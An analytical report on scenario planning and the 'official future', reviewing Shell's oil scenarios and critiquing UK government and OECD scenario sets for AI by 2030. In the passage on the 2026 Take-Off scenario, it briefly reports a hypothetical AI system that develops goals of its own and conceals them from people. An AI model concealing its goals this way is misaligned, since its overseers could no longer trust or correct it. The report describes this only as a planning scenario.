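# How published scenarios of AI's future favour one official future

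## Scenario planning and the idea of an official future

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write several accounts of how events could unfold, usually three or four, and check their decisions against each one. The method grew out of American military planning after the Second World War, and the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made it famous in the 1970s. Companies, charities and governments have used it since. In the past few years, AI companies, governments and think tanks have published scenarios about the future of AI.

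Organisations tend to plan for a single future without ever deciding to, and scenario planners came to call that default the official future. The planners at Shell hoped that presenting several futures side by side would stop organisations from relying on it. But a set of four scenarios can still leave readers believing in one of them, and this is the criticism of published AI scenarios.

### From nuclear war to oil

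The word "scenario" came from Hollywood. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that did research for the US military, started telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Art Kleiner, in strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*, reports that Kahn spent time with film people, and that one of them, Leo Rosten, suggested calling the stories scenarios. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, relay that Rosten thought the term then in use, "screenplay", was not dignified enough.

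By the end of the 1960s Kahn was running another think tank, the Hudson Institute, and offering scenarios to corporations, where many planners had lost faith in their forecasts. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, places this loss of faith before the economic turmoil of the 1970s. Planners complained that their models extrapolated from recent figures for output, spending and cash flow and could not represent social or political change. Energy companies, for example, had invested heavily in chemicals and nuclear power because forecasts showed both industries growing, and ended up with far more capacity than they needed.

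Shell's planning in those years shows the problem from inside a company. The fullest account is by Pierre Wack, who headed planning at Shell's French company before moving to the group's headquarters, where he developed its scenarios with Ted Newland. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which Shell introduced in 1965 to coordinate everything from the oil well to the petrol station. Managers planned the coming year in detail and the next five in outline. The system worked only if the future resembled the past, though nobody had deliberately decided that it would. Managers assumed that demand for oil would grow faster than the economy, so that if they built a refinery too early, a year or two of normal growth would correct the mistake.

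Shell's planners reached the opposite conclusion in two internal studies, the first looking ahead to 2000 and the second 15 years ahead. Both times they found that sellers would soon have more power than buyers in the oil market and that almost no spare capacity would remain. Wack's team then examined the producers country by country. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves, but at the output the oil companies were counting on, its government would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Indonesia needed the money but lacked the reserves. No country had both the oil and the motive to pump as much as the forecasts assumed.

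The team's first set of scenarios for the whole group, in 1971, did little good. The planners took one of the four, which they called "surprise-free", almost whole from the old planning system. In the other three, they varied the producers' taxes, economic growth and the competition from coal and nuclear power. Wack thought that surprise-free futures rarely come to pass, but that a set needs one because managers who can't find their own outlook in it will reject all of it. Shell's first set therefore included the default future on purpose. The four scenarios also had a shared assumption, meaning one that holds in every scenario of a set and so is never tested. In all four, producing governments raised their take in 1975, when an agreement on oil taxes was due for renegotiation.

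In September 1972 the team tried again, with two families of scenarios. In the A family, supply ran short around 1975 and prices jumped. In the B family there was enough oil, and the planners used it to show executives what they would have to believe to go on as before. One B scenario, nicknamed "three miracles", required large discoveries in every oil province at once, producers willing to drain their reserves to meet their customers' needs, and no wars or accidents that would call for spare capacity, because there would be none.

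By 1973 Wack's team was certain the disruption would come and unsure only of its timing and size. They made it the new surprise-free scenario. Only two "phantom" scenarios had the shock arriving late, by five or fifteen years. The planners considered these illusions and used them to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The shock came that autumn, about two years before the date in the 1972 scenarios. Oil had cost about $2 a barrel, and by 1975, according to strategy+business, it cost $13.

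However, Wack estimated that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios. Kleiner credits the energy-crisis scenarios with helping Shell to prosper more than its rivals, but adds that the company often seemed to ignore its scenarios' warnings. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) judge that later sets, which senior leaders took more ownership of, had a far deeper impact, "even if they were perhaps less brilliant or farsighted". Most of these accounts come from people who practise or teach scenario planning, and they cannot show how Shell would have done without it.

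According to a 2013 retrospective in Harvard Business Review, Shell-style planning "has never really been about predicting the future". That may describe the aim, but the 1973 set, the most celebrated in the method's history, came close to a prediction. The planners left open whether governments would respond through markets or through state control. On the main point, they believed one future, which turned out to be roughly right, and set it beside alternatives they did not believe. Wack wanted managers to give up one picture of the world and share another.

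### What "official future" means

The phrase "official future" reached a wide audience through Peter Schwartz, who worked in Shell's planning department and later co-founded Global Business Network (GBN), a consultancy that trained many organisations in scenario planning. *Planning for Multiple Futures* (O'Keefe, 2000), a review of Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View*, describes the official future as "the most likely scenario, or the one the organization desires the most".

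GBN's guide for nonprofits, *What If?* (Scearce and Fulton, 2004), uses a narrower definition that leaves out desire. It defines an official future as an explicit statement of what a group implicitly expects to happen in the outside world. *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution* (Lang and Ramírez, 2024) uses the term "ghost scenario" for the unexamined assumptions about the future in a strategy, which are the same kind of expectations before anyone has stated them. Its example is the British railways. Engineers designed the track for air temperatures of up to 27°C, and rails bent in July 2022, when the temperature passed 40°C. The design relied on an assumption about the climate of the 2020s, whether or not the engineers had thought about it.

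Based on these uses, an official future can be defined as the future an organisation plans for by default, often without stating it. The organisation may expect that future, want it, or both. The best evidence for it is what people build, budget for and schedule, which can differ from what they say when asked.

Expecting a future and wanting it are hard to separate in practice. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, summarise a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a new director asked in 2005 for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the centre's leadership wrote three scenarios that took commercial and foreign space programmes seriously. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. They also preferred to assume that their centre would stay dominant,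 and it is hard to tell which belief supported the other. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the three scenarios and wrote alternatives that kept the old assumptions, although some of the rejected ideas later shaped the centre's strategy.

A future can also serve as a warning. In 1987 Clem Sunter, an executive at the mining company Anglo American who had taken up Wack's ideas, published a bestseller with two scenarios for South Africa. On the "low road" white South Africans fought to keep apartheid; on the "high road" they accepted a multiracial society and pushed for broad economic growth. It was obvious which road was better. The low road made the high road more attractive, but it was not an official future, because Sunter wasn't asking anyone to plan on living in it. Warnings can also fail. During the dot-com boom Kleiner wrote four scenarios for an internet provider. Three described easy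 success, and in the fourth, "Gruel", venture capital dried up. He could not get his clients to take Gruel seriously, and the company no longer exists.

How someone can object to an official future depends on whether it is an expectation, a wish or a warning. If it is an expectation, evidence can count against it. If it is a wish, the argument is about values, and better data won't end it. If it is a warning, critics can ask how likely the bad outcome is and what the person giving the warning wants people to do.

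### Scenarios, forecasts, visions and plans

Spaniol and Rowland collected 77 published definitions of "scenario" and grouped the words that came up most often. By their count, a scenario is a plausible story about the future and forces outside the organisation, and it belongs to a set of real alternatives. Membership of a set came up least, with about a fifth of the words they grouped, which may help explain why people also use "scenario" for a single story published without alternatives.

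In this report, a scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, which its author offers as plausible rather than as a prediction. A forecast states what will happen or how probable it is. Scearce and Fulton define a vision as a clear statement of the future an organisation is striving to achieve, and a strategic plan as a way of moving from the present towards it. The following invented sentences show one subject in all four forms.

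| Form | A sentence about AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2029 AI systems will do most of the research at the leading AI laboratories. | Events, or the forecaster's record over many such estimates |
| Scenario | By 2029 AI systems do most of the research at the leading AI laboratories, and governments depend on the laboratories to explain it. | It couldn't happen, or thinking it through helps nobody decide anything |
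| Vision | By 2029 AI systems do most of the research at the leading AI laboratories, and public inspectors can check all of it. | People have good reasons not to want it |
| Plan | The ministry will hire 200 inspectors by June 2028 and place a team in each leading AI laboratory. | The ministry can't do it, or the inspectors would make no difference |

A scenario and a vision open with the same words, so readers can't tell them apart by grammar alone. They differ in what the author intends, which authors don't always state.

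### The planner's tools

Planners build most scenario sets around critical uncertainties, the factors they judge both important and hard to predict. Each uncertainty becomes an axis with a different outcome at either end, and crossing two axes gives a grid of four scenarios. Wack's team in France drew up a grid like this in 1970, with natural gas supply (large or small) on one axis and French oil policy (unchanged or opened to competition) on the other. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) credits Wack with creating this matrix approach and describes it as consultants' default technique. But Wack found that combining obvious uncertainties led to obvious and conflicting advice, and that the exercise was useful mainly for showing which things were not uncertain after all.

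In a policy-off scenario, the author assumes that the government using it does not act. This lets a ministry use the scenario to test whether a new law would help, which it could not do if the law were already part of the story. A reader unfamiliar with this convention may mistake such scenarios for forecasts of failure.

A stress test checks how a policy performs in each scenario of a set. Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to evaluate their strategies against two of the 1972 crisis scenarios, and used a milder scenario, in which the world muddled through, as a cross-check. If a strategy works in only one scenario, the company is betting on that scenario, and its managers ought to know that.

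In backcasting, the planner chooses a desired future and works back to the steps that would lead to it. The result is closer to a vision with a plan than to an exploration of what might happen. Favouring one future is not a fault in backcasting, as long as readers know they are reading a backcast.

### Who writes AI scenarios

Three kinds of author publish scenarios about AI. AI companies describe a future that they are helping to build. Governments, including Britain's, publish sets of scenarios that officials can use to test policy. Think tanks and small research groups write for officials, companies and the public at once, sometimes as a single story, such as *AI 2027*. All of them have less contact with their readers than Wack did. He could hold unusually long meetings with the managers who had to decide about refineries and tankers, and he could design a new set if the first didn't influence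 them. A published set is read by strangers, who may read only the summary and remember one scenario from it.

Even experts can write several scenarios that all share one view of the world. Schwartz, in *Scenario Planning for the Long-term*, recalls that GBN offered three scenarios for Mexico two weeks before the peso collapsed: "a good scenario, a better scenario, and a best scenario". His explanation is that "we were all just talking to ourselves". Shell's 1973 planners relied on one future about as heavily, but they did so knowingly and had tested the case for it by examining the oil producers one at a time. We can therefore ask whether a set of AI scenarios built to escape the official future can still contain one, and, where it does, whether its authors have argued for that future or only assumed it.

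## How a set of several futures can still favour one

GBN, Shell and Clem Sunter each produced a set of scenarios that leaned towards one future, but in different ways. GBN left the bad outcome out of its scenarios for Mexico, Shell never tested the date of the producers' tax rise in its 1971 set, and Sunter made one of his two roads plainly better. These problems are worth testing for separately. Deciding beforehand what would count as a pass also helps, because a determined critic can find something missing from any set.

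### Three tests

A reader can find a shared assumption by taking a question that matters to a decision, such as whether the great powers will cooperate on AI, and writing down the answer in each scenario. If the answers are all the same, or all fall at one end of the range, the set has a shared assumption. It does not if the answer differs in at least one scenario and that scenario is detailed enough for someone to test a policy in it.

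Authors have to hold most of the world fixed or they would never finish, so shared assumptions aren't always a fault. A shared assumption becomes a problem when informed people dispute it and a decision based on the scenarios would change if it were false. Authors who rely on such an assumption ought to say so and argue for it.

A favoured scenario is the one whose position, name, detail or tone encourages readers to adopt it. A reader can test for one by checking each of these cues and seeing whether most point to the same scenario. If they point to different ones, the test finds no favoured scenario. Some scenario always has the happiest outcome, so a happy outcome is weak evidence on its own. A reader working alone also has to guess how others will react, so it is better to show the set to a group of people and ask which scenario they prefer or would plan for.

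An omitted region is a group of combinations that the axes allow, or could have allowed, but that no scenario describes. Any short set of scenarios leaves out most combinations, so gaps alone are not enough for a positive result. The reader plots the scenarios on the axes, crosses out the combinations that the authors have shown to be incoherent, and looks at how the remaining gaps are distributed. The result is negative if they are scattered, and positive if they cluster on one side, because a whole kind of future is then missing. The reader also checks where the axes end, since no scenario can include anything beyond those points.

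These tests show which future a set of scenarios would lead its readers towards, but not whether an organisation has adopted that future as its official one. To find that out, we would have to look at what the organisation funds and schedules.

### How GO-Science made its first set

Two sets of scenarios from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) suit these tests well. Officials drew up the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), in 2023 for that year's AI Safety Summit. GO-Science replaced it in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It used the same method and published a list of its main changes, so we can see how the office revised its picture of AI in less than three years.

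In 2023 GO-Science started with 27 uncertain factors, such as how much computing power developers would be able to get, and grouped them into five critical uncertainties. For each one it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For cooperation, for instance, countries either shared resources and aligned their rules, or withheld resources and regulated in different directions. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 32 possible combinations.

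Thirty-two scenarios were too many to use, so the team compared each end of each axis with the ends of the others and looked for outcomes that didn't make sense together. There are 40 pairs to check. Rejecting one pair removes eight combinations, because the other three axes can be combined in 2 × 2 × 2 ways. Rejecting a few pairs can therefore eliminate most of the combinations. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts then voted, and GO-Science kept five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. It admitted that the either/or ends were unrealistic, and in the finished scenarios it used scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

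| 2023 scenario | Global cooperation | Capability | Open access | Safety | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

On four of the axes, the scores cover both halves of the scale, but no scenario scores above the midpoint on cooperation, even though half of the original 32 combinations had high cooperation. The scenario closest to high cooperation is AI Disappoints, in which countries grow more willing to work together as climate change gets worse. The 2023 scenarios therefore share an assumption of weak or middling cooperation and leave out strong cooperation.

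The consistency checks don't seem to explain the missing scenario. GO-Science says its experts thought high cooperation fitted well with controlled access, safer systems and wide use. Advanced AI on a Knife Edge already has all three, so raising its cooperation score would have produced something close to the missing scenario. The experts also thought very capable AI might start an arms race, which counts against that version. But GO-Science went against its experts' expectations in AI Disappoints, which has neither the open access nor the poor safety they associated with weak AI. GO-Science's description of its method doesn't list the 13 candidates that passed the checks, so it is unclear whether strong cooperation was ruled out by the checks or by the vote.

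The gap matters because GO-Science recommended more cooperation after every one of the five narratives, calling it a "low regret" action, meaning one worth taking whichever future arrives. Officials can't use the set to check that advice. They would need a narrative in which countries had agreed on rules for AI, so that they could look for what went wrong, such as cheating or rules that nobody could update fast enough. The closest thing in the set is one example in a table of possible shocks.

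Some other assumptions shared by the set are easier to defend, because GO-Science declared them and readers can see what they might dispute. It listed four trends, not including weak cooperation, that readers should take to be present to some extent behind all five scenarios. Frontier models, meaning the most capable general ones, would keep improving. A few companies would stay at or near the front. Existing harms would probably get worse, and machine learning would spread further through online services. GO-Science also gave reasons, such as industry experts' expectation that companies would train the next generation of models with about ten times as much computing power.

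The text of the 2023 set shows very little sign of a favoured scenario. Most of the names are discouraging, and GO-Science deliberately left out anything "largely benign or favourable". It put AI's possible benefits into a separate vision, with AI-generated pictures of a futuristic city and a driverless car. Unlike the scenarios, the vision has no scores and no account of the events that lead to it.

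However, GO-Science also commissioned workshops in which 32 members of the public discussed the scenarios. They preferred AI Disappoints, the scenario in which the technology achieves least. One participant found the other scenarios gloomier and said of this one that "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Their preference doesn't show what officials would choose, but it suggests that readers can still favour one future when every future is unpleasant, because they can pick the least frightening one.

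### The case for and against leaving government out

GO-Science wrote its 2023 and 2026 scenarios "policy-off", meaning without assuming new government policy, so that officials could test new laws against them. This also lets many departments bring different ideas to the same five futures.

In 2023 GO-Science reasoned that scenarios without new British policy should all be difficult, because most of its experts thought governments would have to act for AI to go well.

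A scenario in which the UK government does not act still seems useful, even if it is unrealistic. GO-Science itself called it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030, although plausibility was one of its principles for the set. Medical researchers compare a new drug with a placebo to learn what the drug does, even when most patients outside the trial would get some treatment. A scenario without government action can likewise show what government action would change, as long as readers understand that it is a comparison.

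More worryingly, the experts' opinion became part of the test. If AI causes serious trouble in all five futures until the government steps in, the need for intervention is an assumption built into all of them. The experts may well be right, but officials can't use the scenarios as evidence that intervention is needed. They also have no scenario in which companies, courts and customers solve most of the problems without new policy, and a new law would do little but add costs.

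The 2026 set partly weakens this reasoning and partly supports it. It is also policy-off, yet it includes a largely favourable scenario, Augmented Growth, so a policy-off set doesn't have to leave good futures out. But that scenario depends on safety standards that GO-Science says allies have set together, "including the EU and Five Eyes nations". The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Britain, and it is hard to see how they could have agreed on standards without British ministers acting. The good future that GO-Science eventually wrote therefore seems to have needed some policy, which is roughly what the experts had said in 2023.

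Leaving policy out can also remove a cause of events, as well as the response to them. GO-Science says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on how widely people use AI, especially if distrust leads to significant government intervention, but it rules such intervention out of scope. Its notes on the evidence add that in none of the five scenarios has regulation or public backlash prevented AI's advance. Populist parties campaign against AI in Slow Burn, and there are large protests in Transformation Economy, but nobody wins an election and passes a law that stops AI, although that might be the future that interests politicians most.

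The 2023 workshops offer some evidence on whether policy-off scenarios make readers too pessimistic. The organisers told participants at the start that the scenarios concentrated on risks, and reminded them throughout, but participants still found risks easier to imagine than benefits. GO-Science thought the design had probably contributed, but noted that people had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenarios, so we can't tell how much the policy-off scenarios made them more pessimistic. Such scenarios work well in a stress test, where officials supply the missing policy themselves, but less well for someone who reads them alone and doesn't take that step.

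### What changed in 2026

For the second set, GO-Science kept the original critical uncertainties with small adjustments. After peer review, it made the effect on jobs a separate, sixth uncertainty, to avoid confusing how much people use AI with how many of them it replaces. It also rewrote all the evidence and narratives. Six uncertainties with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, but GO-Science gives no new figures for how it narrowed them down.

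| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Global cooperation | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
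| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

(The scores come from the narratives. In its list of changes GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.)

Every axis now has at least one scenario at each end, which is an improvement on 2023. But the numbers in the two tables aren't directly comparable, because the ends of the axes have moved. GO-Science explains that 1 and 5 are the limits of what seemed plausible for 2030 as seen from 2026, not of what could ever happen.

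In 2023 the low end of the capability axis meant gradual improvement in systems that answered when prompted. In 2026 it means AI that outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, writes nearly all code, and handles well-defined tasks about as well as a competent human assistant. GO-Science says that a score of 1 still means systems "substantially more capable than those available today".

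Most of this reflects new evidence. GO-Science cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete on its own. The software tasks that the best models finished about half the time grew from around 4 minutes long in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A scenario in which AI in 2030 could only answer prompts would have been out of date on publication. The end date also stayed the same, which left less time for surprises.

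But saying that AI won't get worse is different from saying that it will get much better. GO-Science mentions reasons why progress might slow, including a shortage of public training text before 2030 and slower growth in computing power. None of these implies that progress will stop, and the assumption of further progress looks well supported. It is still a shared assumption, though GO-Science states it openly and argues for it.

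GO-Science changed its "AI Disappoints" scenario to "Slow Burn" to reflect that AI was "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", even if the highest capabilities took longer to arrive. The new version keeps more of the old disappointment than its name suggests. The market corrects in 2028, many start-ups collapse, and AI adds very little to economic growth. GO-Science thought the old title too final partly because companies could still find new ways to build existing systems into products.

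GO-Science dropped the old scenario as "unlikely", which is an odd reason for a scenario set, especially as it says elsewhere that the likelihood of each scenario is outside its scope. Planners include unlikely futures so that somebody will think about them. Dropping the scenario was learning if it had become impossible, but if it had only become improbable, GO-Science was also bringing the set closer to what it expected to happen. What the 2023 version said about capability can fairly be called impossible, but what it said about investment and public enthusiasm can't, so there the change looks like both learning and the start of an official future.

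GO-Science added the Augmented Growth scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In it, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment is stable, real wages rise and the economy booms. The scenario fills the largest gap in the 2023 set. Officials can now ask whether a policy designed for bad outcomes would do damage in a good one.

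It is also the best candidate for a favoured scenario. It has an attractive name, a green chart where Take-Off's is red, and the highest scores for security and cooperation. GO-Science asks officials which scenario is best for the UK and how their work could bring it about, and for many departments this one will be the obvious answer. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), a policy paper published a week before the set, sets out similar hopes, including productivity gains, new sources of growth, and returns to workers as well as firms.

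Some cues suggest that the scenarios don't favour Augmented Growth. Its narrative is shorter than Transformation Economy's, and it describes workers who lose skills and struggle when their AI systems fail, a shortage of computing power, and countries that suspect each other of evading the safety rules. Its likeness to government policy is also weak evidence, since almost any government would like growth with stable employment. On balance the test is positive, but it shows only that the government would prefer Augmented Growth. Asking officials to choose a preferred future and work towards it is backcasting, which is what GO-Science calls it. Augmented Growth would become an official future if departments started to write budgets that only worked in that scenario.

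The other names also became more positive. The "Wild West" became Open Frontier, a more favourable name for the same part of American history. AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy, although unemployment in it reaches the level of a recession. GO-Science says it wanted to show more of the opportunities in Open Frontier, and the text does. GO-Science gives no reason for the change to Transformation Economy, and a reader who saw only the titles would think its view of AI and jobs had become much more cheerful.

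**Global cooperation.** The 2023 gap has closed only in part. Augmented Growth scores 5 on this axis, but the high end now describes less cooperation than it did in 2023. In 2023 it meant shared resources, aligned regulation and less conflict. In 2026 it means that countries agree on common standards and supply chains stay fairly stable, while strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue. Even in Augmented Growth, compliance with the international standards is only partial.

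GO-Science cites evidence that global tensions are at their highest since the aftermath of the Second World War, and describes cooperation on AI as increasingly fragmented. Because its scenarios look less than five years ahead, it may not have thought an end to the rivalry between the United States and China worth including. That choice has a basis in evidence, but it also means that every scenario includes the rivalry, so officials can't use the set to ask what Britain should do if it eases. The table of scores doesn't show this gap, because futures in which the rivalry eases lie beyond the end of the axis.

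**Very capable AI.** In 2023 two scenarios had the top score for capability, one with a safety score of 1 and the other with 4. GO-Science merged them because they overlapped, and gave the result, Take-Off, a security score of 1. Take-Off is now the only scenario with the most capable AI, and its leading system has developed goals of its own and conceals them. When an extreme appears in only one scenario, readers see it only in combination with that scenario's other features. The 2026 set therefore has no scenario in which people can control extremely capable AI, or in which it arrives while countries are cooperating.

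GO-Science argues that safety measures tend to lag further behind when capability improves faster, and that nobody has a reliable method for making AI do what its operators intend. Those are good reasons to include Take-Off, but they show a tendency, which isn't enough to justify leaving the alternative out. GO-Science gives no new evidence that the alternative had become incoherent.

The 2026 set also lacks a scenario in which AI is capable but few people use it. The earlier scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, whereas every 2026 scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. GO-Science lists this among the set's limitations, and says that high capability could coexist with low adoption if the law, organisations or culture stood in the way. But a department that tests its plans against the five scenarios won't come across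 that possibility unless someone there has read the limitations.

### What GO-Science expects and what it wants

The 2026 set also comes with key findings, which give a better idea of what GO-Science expects than any single scenario does. It expects global competition to continue. It expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, although in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at the frontier. It also expects AI to become the main source of growth in British productivity, although in Slow Burn the gains are modest. GO-Science describes the findings as patterns that recur across most or all of the futures and asks readers not to treat them as predictions. But GO-Science itself uses the word "expected", and a busy official may well read the findings and skip the narratives.

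These expectations fit Transformation Economy at least as well as they fit Augmented Growth. The future GO-Science seems to expect therefore differs from the one its readers are most likely to want. That counts against the simplest version of the charge, that a set of scenarios implicitly presents one future as both likely and desirable.

The assumptions common to all five scenarios may have more influence than either. In her foreword, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, says she hopes the set will become a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government. GO-Science wants departments to plan consistently, and their plans are easier to compare if they all start from the same futures. GO-Science also encourages departments to write their own versions, as the health department did when it took high AI capability as given. But if every department starts from the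 same five scenarios, none of them will test the assumptions those scenarios share.

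## Sets ordered from good to bad or from slow to fast

GO-Science placed its 2026 scenarios on six axes, which is more than most readers can keep in mind. Many other authors arrange their scenarios along a single line. This is easier to follow, but readers may draw conclusions from whether a scenario sits in the middle or near one end.

A good, middling and bad triad ranks three futures by how welcome each would be. A speed-ordered set arranges futures by how fast AI improves, and its authors leave open, at least officially, whether faster is better. A two-way choice has only two futures, such as the "slowdown" and "race" endings of *AI 2027*.

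Readers can mistake an order of speed for an order of desirability without noticing. Someone who fears AI will probably read a list that runs from slow to fast as running from good to bad, and an investor in AI companies may read it as running from bad to good.

### The trouble with a middle

In *The Art of the Long View*, Schwartz told planners to be wary of ending up with three scenarios. People new to the method tend to pick out the middle one as the most likely and then use it as a forecast, so the organisation goes back to planning for a single future.

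A triad also mixes up what is likely with what people want. "Good" and "bad" describe how welcome a future would be, but planners also need to know how probable it is, and a single scale can't show both. The good case sounds like wishful thinking and the bad case like gloom, so readers settle on the middle case as the realistic one, although nobody has argued for it. A future that is both terrible and likely goes at the far end of the scale, where it looks like an outlier. The range can also be too narrow, as it was in GBN's scenarios for Mexico.

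Research on shopping suggests why the middle might attract people. In 1989 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect, in which a product tends to gain buyers when it becomes the middle option. Suppose a shop sells a kettle for £40 and a better one for £80, then adds a third for £160. Some customers who would have bought the £40 kettle now buy the £80 one, although neither kettle has changed. In 1992 Simonson and the psychologist Amos Tversky explained the effect as a dislike of extremes. If readers treat futures in the same way, an author can make a dramatic scenario look moderate by putting a more dramatic one next to it.

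It is unclear how well this carries over to policy. The £80 kettle is a compromise because it gives up some quality for a lower price, but a future halfway between two others isn't a compromise between them, and its position is no reason to think it likely. Shoppers also get the kettle they choose, whereas officials can choose only which future to plan for. But officials have to defend that choice to ministers and auditors. Simonson found that the effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others, so officials may be more prone to it than shoppers.

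The forecasting researchers Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal studied a closer case, people using scenarios to forecast product demand. They concluded that optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can make both the forecasts and the production decisions worse. However, a demand forecaster has to produce a number and soon learns from sales whether it was right, while someone reading about AI in 2030 doesn't need a number until the budget is due and will wait years to find out how wrong it was. These experiments give good reason to suspect that a middle scenario attracts readers, but they didn't test readers of AI scenarios. A publisher could run such a test cheaply.

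### What a single line is good for

It is still sensible to order scenarios along a single line, such as the speed of AI, because officials can then tell what made a policy fail in one scenario and not another. If the scenarios also differ in the state of the world economy and the mood of the public, officials can't tell which difference was responsible. GO-Science's Take-Off has this problem because it combines extremely capable AI with very poor security.

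Comparing only two futures can even put a monetary value on the choice between them. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for RAND, compared a future in which developers build AI to assist people with one in which they build it to act autonomously. Giving up the autonomous path until 2045 would have an economic cost, and Sytsma estimated that benefits missing from the model, such as safety or a fairer distribution of income, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for it, depending on attitudes to risk. This figure gives a government something specific to debate, which a set of loosely related stories does not, but it is useful only if the government really has to choose between those two paths.

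A line is also easier to check against events, as a recent set from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, shows.

### The OECD's four speeds

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios for AI capability, based on a literature review, trends in test results and interviews with nine experts. It is an OECD working paper, published in February, and doesn't represent the organisation's official views. The scenarios draw partly on METR's figures for the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. For software tasks, that length had been doubling about every seven months.

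| OECD scenario | What happens to the trend | Software tasks AI can do in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Task length doubles once more, then stops growing | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Task length keeps doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

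(These are days of 24 hours, so 24 days is about 14 working weeks.)

Hobbs and colleagues scored each scenario on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, using a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. No ability scores lower in a faster scenario than in a slower one. The scenarios therefore share the assumption, which the researchers state, that different abilities keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to one another.

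Eight variants loosen that assumption, two for each scenario. In Digital-Only AI, AI keeps improving at computer tasks but robots stay clumsy. In Simple Robots, general progress slows while robots improve. Forgetful AI departs furthest from the assumption, because weak memory makes it worse at social interaction than the AI in Progress Slows, a slower scenario. But each variant gets only about a paragraph and a row of scores, while the main scenarios also get a historical comparison and arguments for and against, so a reader in a hurry will probably remember the main scenarios and their order rather than the variants.

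"Progress Continues" may read as the default because its name suggests that nothing unusual has to happen. It is also the only scenario that leaves the trend as it is, and its historical comparison is Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer chips' power over five decades. The other scenarios are compared with passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off, antibiotics, whose discovery slowed, and DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster. The wording of the arguments also slightly favours Progress Continues. Hobbs and colleagues argue against Progress Stalls by saying that some useful new algorithms are "likely" to appear by 2030, but they say against Progress Continues only that present weaknesses "may prove difficult" to fix and that the gains from more computing power may not last.

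Hobbs and colleagues give all four scenarios the same layout and assign them no probabilities, and a set of four has no single middle scenario. When they asked their experts what they expected by 2030, the answers matched both Progress Slows and Progress Continues, and all the experts thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. On its web page for the paper, the OECD calls the four scenarios together, rather than any one of them, "a baseline". The set does seem to lean towards its two middle scenarios, but Hobbs and colleagues report this as expert opinion rather than hiding it in the design.

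Hobbs and colleagues also lean towards one future as the likely one, and they say very little about which future anyone wants. They describe what AI can do in each scenario and mostly leave out whether people are better off. The charge that authors merge the expected future with the desired one therefore fails for this set.

"Continues" can also mislead because it refers to the rate of progress. In that scenario, AI changes as much between 2025 and 2030 as it did between 2020 and 2025. A ministry that orders software, trains staff and writes contracts around today's AI therefore makes Progress Stalls its official future, even though the experts' expectations point to the two scenarios above it.

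That ministry would already have been out of date when the paper appeared. GO-Science cites METR figures that put the length of software tasks at 12 hours in February 2026, three times what Progress Stalls allows for 2030. Even under Progress Continues, the figure for February 2026 would have been only about four hours. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and software is only one of the seven kinds of task they extrapolated, so this doesn't settle what will happen to robots or driverless cars. But it does rule out the bottom of the range for software, which a reader could see by comparing two numbers. Checking whether a story with a dozen interacting parts was out of date would take much longer.

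Once Progress Stalls, the bottom scenario, is ruled out, three scenarios remain and Progress Continues is in the middle. A set that avoided the compromise effect when it was published could therefore become subject to it a few months later, even if its text hasn't changed. Authors who update their scenarios should check which of the remaining ones is now in the middle.

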